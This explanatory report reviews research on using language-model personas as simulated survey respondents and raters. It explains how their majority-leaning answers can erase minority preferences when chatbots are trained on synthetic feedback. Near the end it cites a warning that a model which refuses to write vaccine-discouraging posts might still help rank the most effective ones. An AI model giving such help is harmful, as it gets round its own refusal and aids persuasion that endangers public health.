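Random answers score 0.63 on accuracy, so the accuracy figures look better than they are. The earlier answers did help the model rank people, as the correlations show. Synthetic answers varied less than human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average synthetic answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about the error to expect from averaging the answers of eight randomly chosen people (1/0.35² ≈ 8). Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better than GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, which reached a correlation of 0.23.

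Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gained much more from personal data in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The current version of their study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

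On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3% of participants' answers. Demographic personas matched 60.4%, and personas with the interview and the other survey answers matched 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The richer prompt also raised the spread of the synthetic answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

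The two studies probably got different results because the personal data in Park's study were closer to the questions. Park's team removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng's team asked about new subjects on which the earlier answers had less bearing. Even a statistical model trained on 650 people's answers to the new questions reached a correlation below 0.29, so the records contained little that any method could use. The results from the economic games fit this explanation. Interviews and surveys contained little about how people play the games, and the richer prompt had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

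This agrees with the CFO study, where past answers to the same question helped far more than a company profile did. It suggests that a simulated rater needs the real person's earlier ratings of similar replies, and that a long biography is a poor substitute for them.

The simulated respondents' attitudes were still too closely tied to their politics. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 among demographic personas and 0.38 with the richer prompt. This error matters particularly to AI developers, because a panel of such raters would contain too few people whose views cut across party lines.

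Peng's synthetic respondents were also too favourable to technology. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A developer who asked them whether the public wants AI to make a particular decision would probably overestimate public support. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly. Simulated users with that much knowledge would be a poor test of whether a chatbot misleads people who know little about loans, although this is an inference, because Peng's team studied survey answers, not conversations.

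### Predicting how people react

Developers also want to know how people will react to something new, such as a different warning or a refusal. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 answered as the participants under each condition, and the difference in its answers between conditions was the predicted effect.

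The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies made public after the model's training data ended. They were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology pointed out in a commentary.

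Economists have had less success using models to predict which information moves people most. In Wu and colleagues' replication, the model's reactions to inflation news only loosely matched people's, and Zarifhonarvar's two models disagreed about which central bank messages worked best. One likely reason is that the 70 experiments covered many subjects, and telling a strong intervention from a weak one is easier than ranking 18 versions of the same message. Ashokkumar's team found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once, although the model still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. A developer choosing between ten wordings of a refusal also has to rank similar messages, which is the harder task.

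Like GPT-4, the best models in HouseholdBench exaggerated reactions. In the five experiments that Park's team ran, the median effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic personas and 4.9 times too large with the richer prompt. Five experiments are few, and the human effect in one of them was close to zero. Effect sizes are differences divided by the standard deviation, so a standard deviation 0.70 times the human one would inflate them by a factor of only 1.4. If the spread in the experiments was similar to that in the survey, most of the exaggeration came from overly large differences between conditions.

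### Raters that agree more than people do

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave about 2,900 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, lifespan, health and hardship at work. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that the model picked the life most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

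Simple arithmetic explains how a model can beat a human here. Suppose that a share p of people, more than half, prefer one of the two lives. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

while a model that picks the majority's choice with probability a agrees with a random person with probability

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

The model agrees with a random person more often than another person would whenever it picks the majority's choice more often than a random person does. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives and the model picks the majority's choice 90% of the time, it agrees with a random person 66% of the time, while two random people agree 58% of the time.

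Simulated respondents that give the majority's answer are useful for learning what most people prefer, which was the aim of Abdel Haq and colleagues. The model's valuations of a longer life and of less hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. The same tendency is a reason for caution about simulated raters. A developer might accept them because they agree with human raters more often than human raters agree with each other, but a panel that always gives the majority's answer passes that test easily while leaving out all minority views.

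Telling simulated raters to represent particular groups doesn't reliably solve this. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate how much harm false or disputed claims could do to specific groups, a judgment that helps fact-checkers decide what to check first. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person, whose rating should lie between the men's and the women's. On four divisive topics, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition for at least 80% of claims. Noise may explain some of the failures, because when the men's and women's ratings are nearly equal, a third rating will often fall outside them by chance.

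They also checked whether the models showed a gap between men and women on claims about abortion, where researchers expect one, and no gap on harmless statements such as that a circle is round. None of the nine models did both. On abortion, a GPT-3.5 version from 2023 gave women's ratings 3.4 points above men's, while the gap was 0.4 with GPT-4.1 and −0.1 with GPT-5-mini. A developer's choice of model would therefore determine whether women appeared to disagree with men completely or not at all. Training the models on human ratings, or showing them examples, generally brought the gaps closer to expectations but did little to make the average more consistent.

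### How a minority preference disappears

Suppose a developer wants to improve a chatbot's replies to people who describe mild symptoms, and is comparing two. One is short and reassuring, and the other lists the warning signs that mean someone should see a doctor. Of 100 real people, 70 prefer the short reply. The other 30 prefer the list, many of them because they or a relative once had an illness that a doctor missed.

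The developer replaces the human raters with 100 personas described by age, sex and education. The descriptions don't include the missed illness, so each synthetic rater gives the most likely answer, and all 100 choose the short reply. Santurkar and colleagues found similarly one-sided answers when they tested an early model trained on human feedback.

The developer then turns the ratings into scores. In the usual method, the difference between the scores of replies A and B satisfies

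share who prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A)).

The real people's 70% gives a difference of 0.85. Unanimous ratings would push the difference up without limit, but suppose that training stops when it corresponds to 99%, which is a difference of 4.6. Training then makes the chatbot favour the reply with the higher score:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((score A − score B)/β),

where β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the odds were even to begin with and β is 1, the chatbot gives the short reply 70% of the time after human feedback and 99% of the time after synthetic feedback. The warning signs have almost vanished, and the people who wanted them are the ones most likely to need them.

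Human feedback doesn't always protect the minority either. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would give the short reply more than 99.9% of the time even after learning from the real 70–30 split. But the developer's records would still contain the 30 minority votes. Someone could notice them, find out who cast them, and have the chatbot ask users which kind of reply they want. The synthetic records contain no minority votes, and if the same personas test the finished chatbot, they will all approve of it.

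| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Demographic personas give nearly the same answer | Researchers have measured this for inflation expectations and for opinions |
| Simulated ratings lose the minority's choice | An inference, which fits GPT-5.4's tendency to pick the majority's choice |
| Training strengthens the majority's choice | Follows from the formulas, with the strength depending on β |
| Users with the minority preference get worse replies | An inference, because none of these studies trained a chatbot on simulated ratings |

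The developer could avoid the loss at the rating stage by sampling each rating from the model's probabilities. This works only if the model gives the less popular reply a probability close to 30%.

### Training for a range of views

Researchers have therefore trained models to reproduce the whole split of human answers. One common way is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ h(k) × log(h(k)/m(k)),

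where h(k) is the share of people who choose option k and m(k) is the model's probability for it. If people split 70–30 and the model's probabilities are 99% and 1%, the loss is 0.78. At 60% and 40% it is 0.02, and at 70% and 30% it is zero. Most of the penalty comes from giving 1% to an answer that 30% of people choose, so this loss protects minorities in a way that a reward for the most popular answer does not.

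The method requires data on how people's answers split, so it saves money only if the model also improves on questions it wasn't trained on. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned two small open models on data from 210 experiments. The tuned models' predictions were 12% and 13% closer to the human distributions than those of GPT-4o, a much larger but now outdated model.

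Park's team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on others. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of answers to the General Social Survey, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did with the richer prompt. Across eight measures of distortion, it closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic personas and people, compared with 53.5% for Opus. Fine-tuning on demographic facts alone closed only 28%, so the training helped mainly when the model had detailed information about each person.

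In the economic games, however, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Its average error still fell to 0.24, below the 0.29 of the Opus simulations. A developer who judged the two by average error would have preferred the fine-tuned model.

All these models predict what people would say. A chatbot still has to choose one reply, but developers can at least use predicted splits, such as 70–30, to see which choices divide users.

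### Screening replies before asking people

Supporters of simulation can accept most of this and still use synthetic respondents for early screening. A developer with 20 candidate replies can drop the least promising and show the rest to people. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar's team got more accurate forecasts by combining model and human predictions than from either alone. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that most studies have used only a small fraction of the methods that could make simulations more accurate. It suggests, among other things, having the model predict answers as an expert instead of playing a persona, so a developer could ask directly what share of people would prefer each reply.

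If screening predicts an effect twice as large as the real one, a developer who relies on that prediction to choose a sample size will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. This is because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Screening can also be misused. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination, and Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such messages might still help someone choose the most effective one.

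The human check should include replies on which the simulated raters agree, because they may agree only because the simulation has left out a minority view. Sending only disputed cases to people would save money but miss these omissions. Asking 30 randomly chosen people about a unanimous case gives a 96% chance of finding at least one member of a 10% minority, and a larger follow-up can show whether the disagreement is real or a careless click. The same 30 people would miss a 1% minority about three times in four, and finding one member of it with 95% confidence would take about 300 people.
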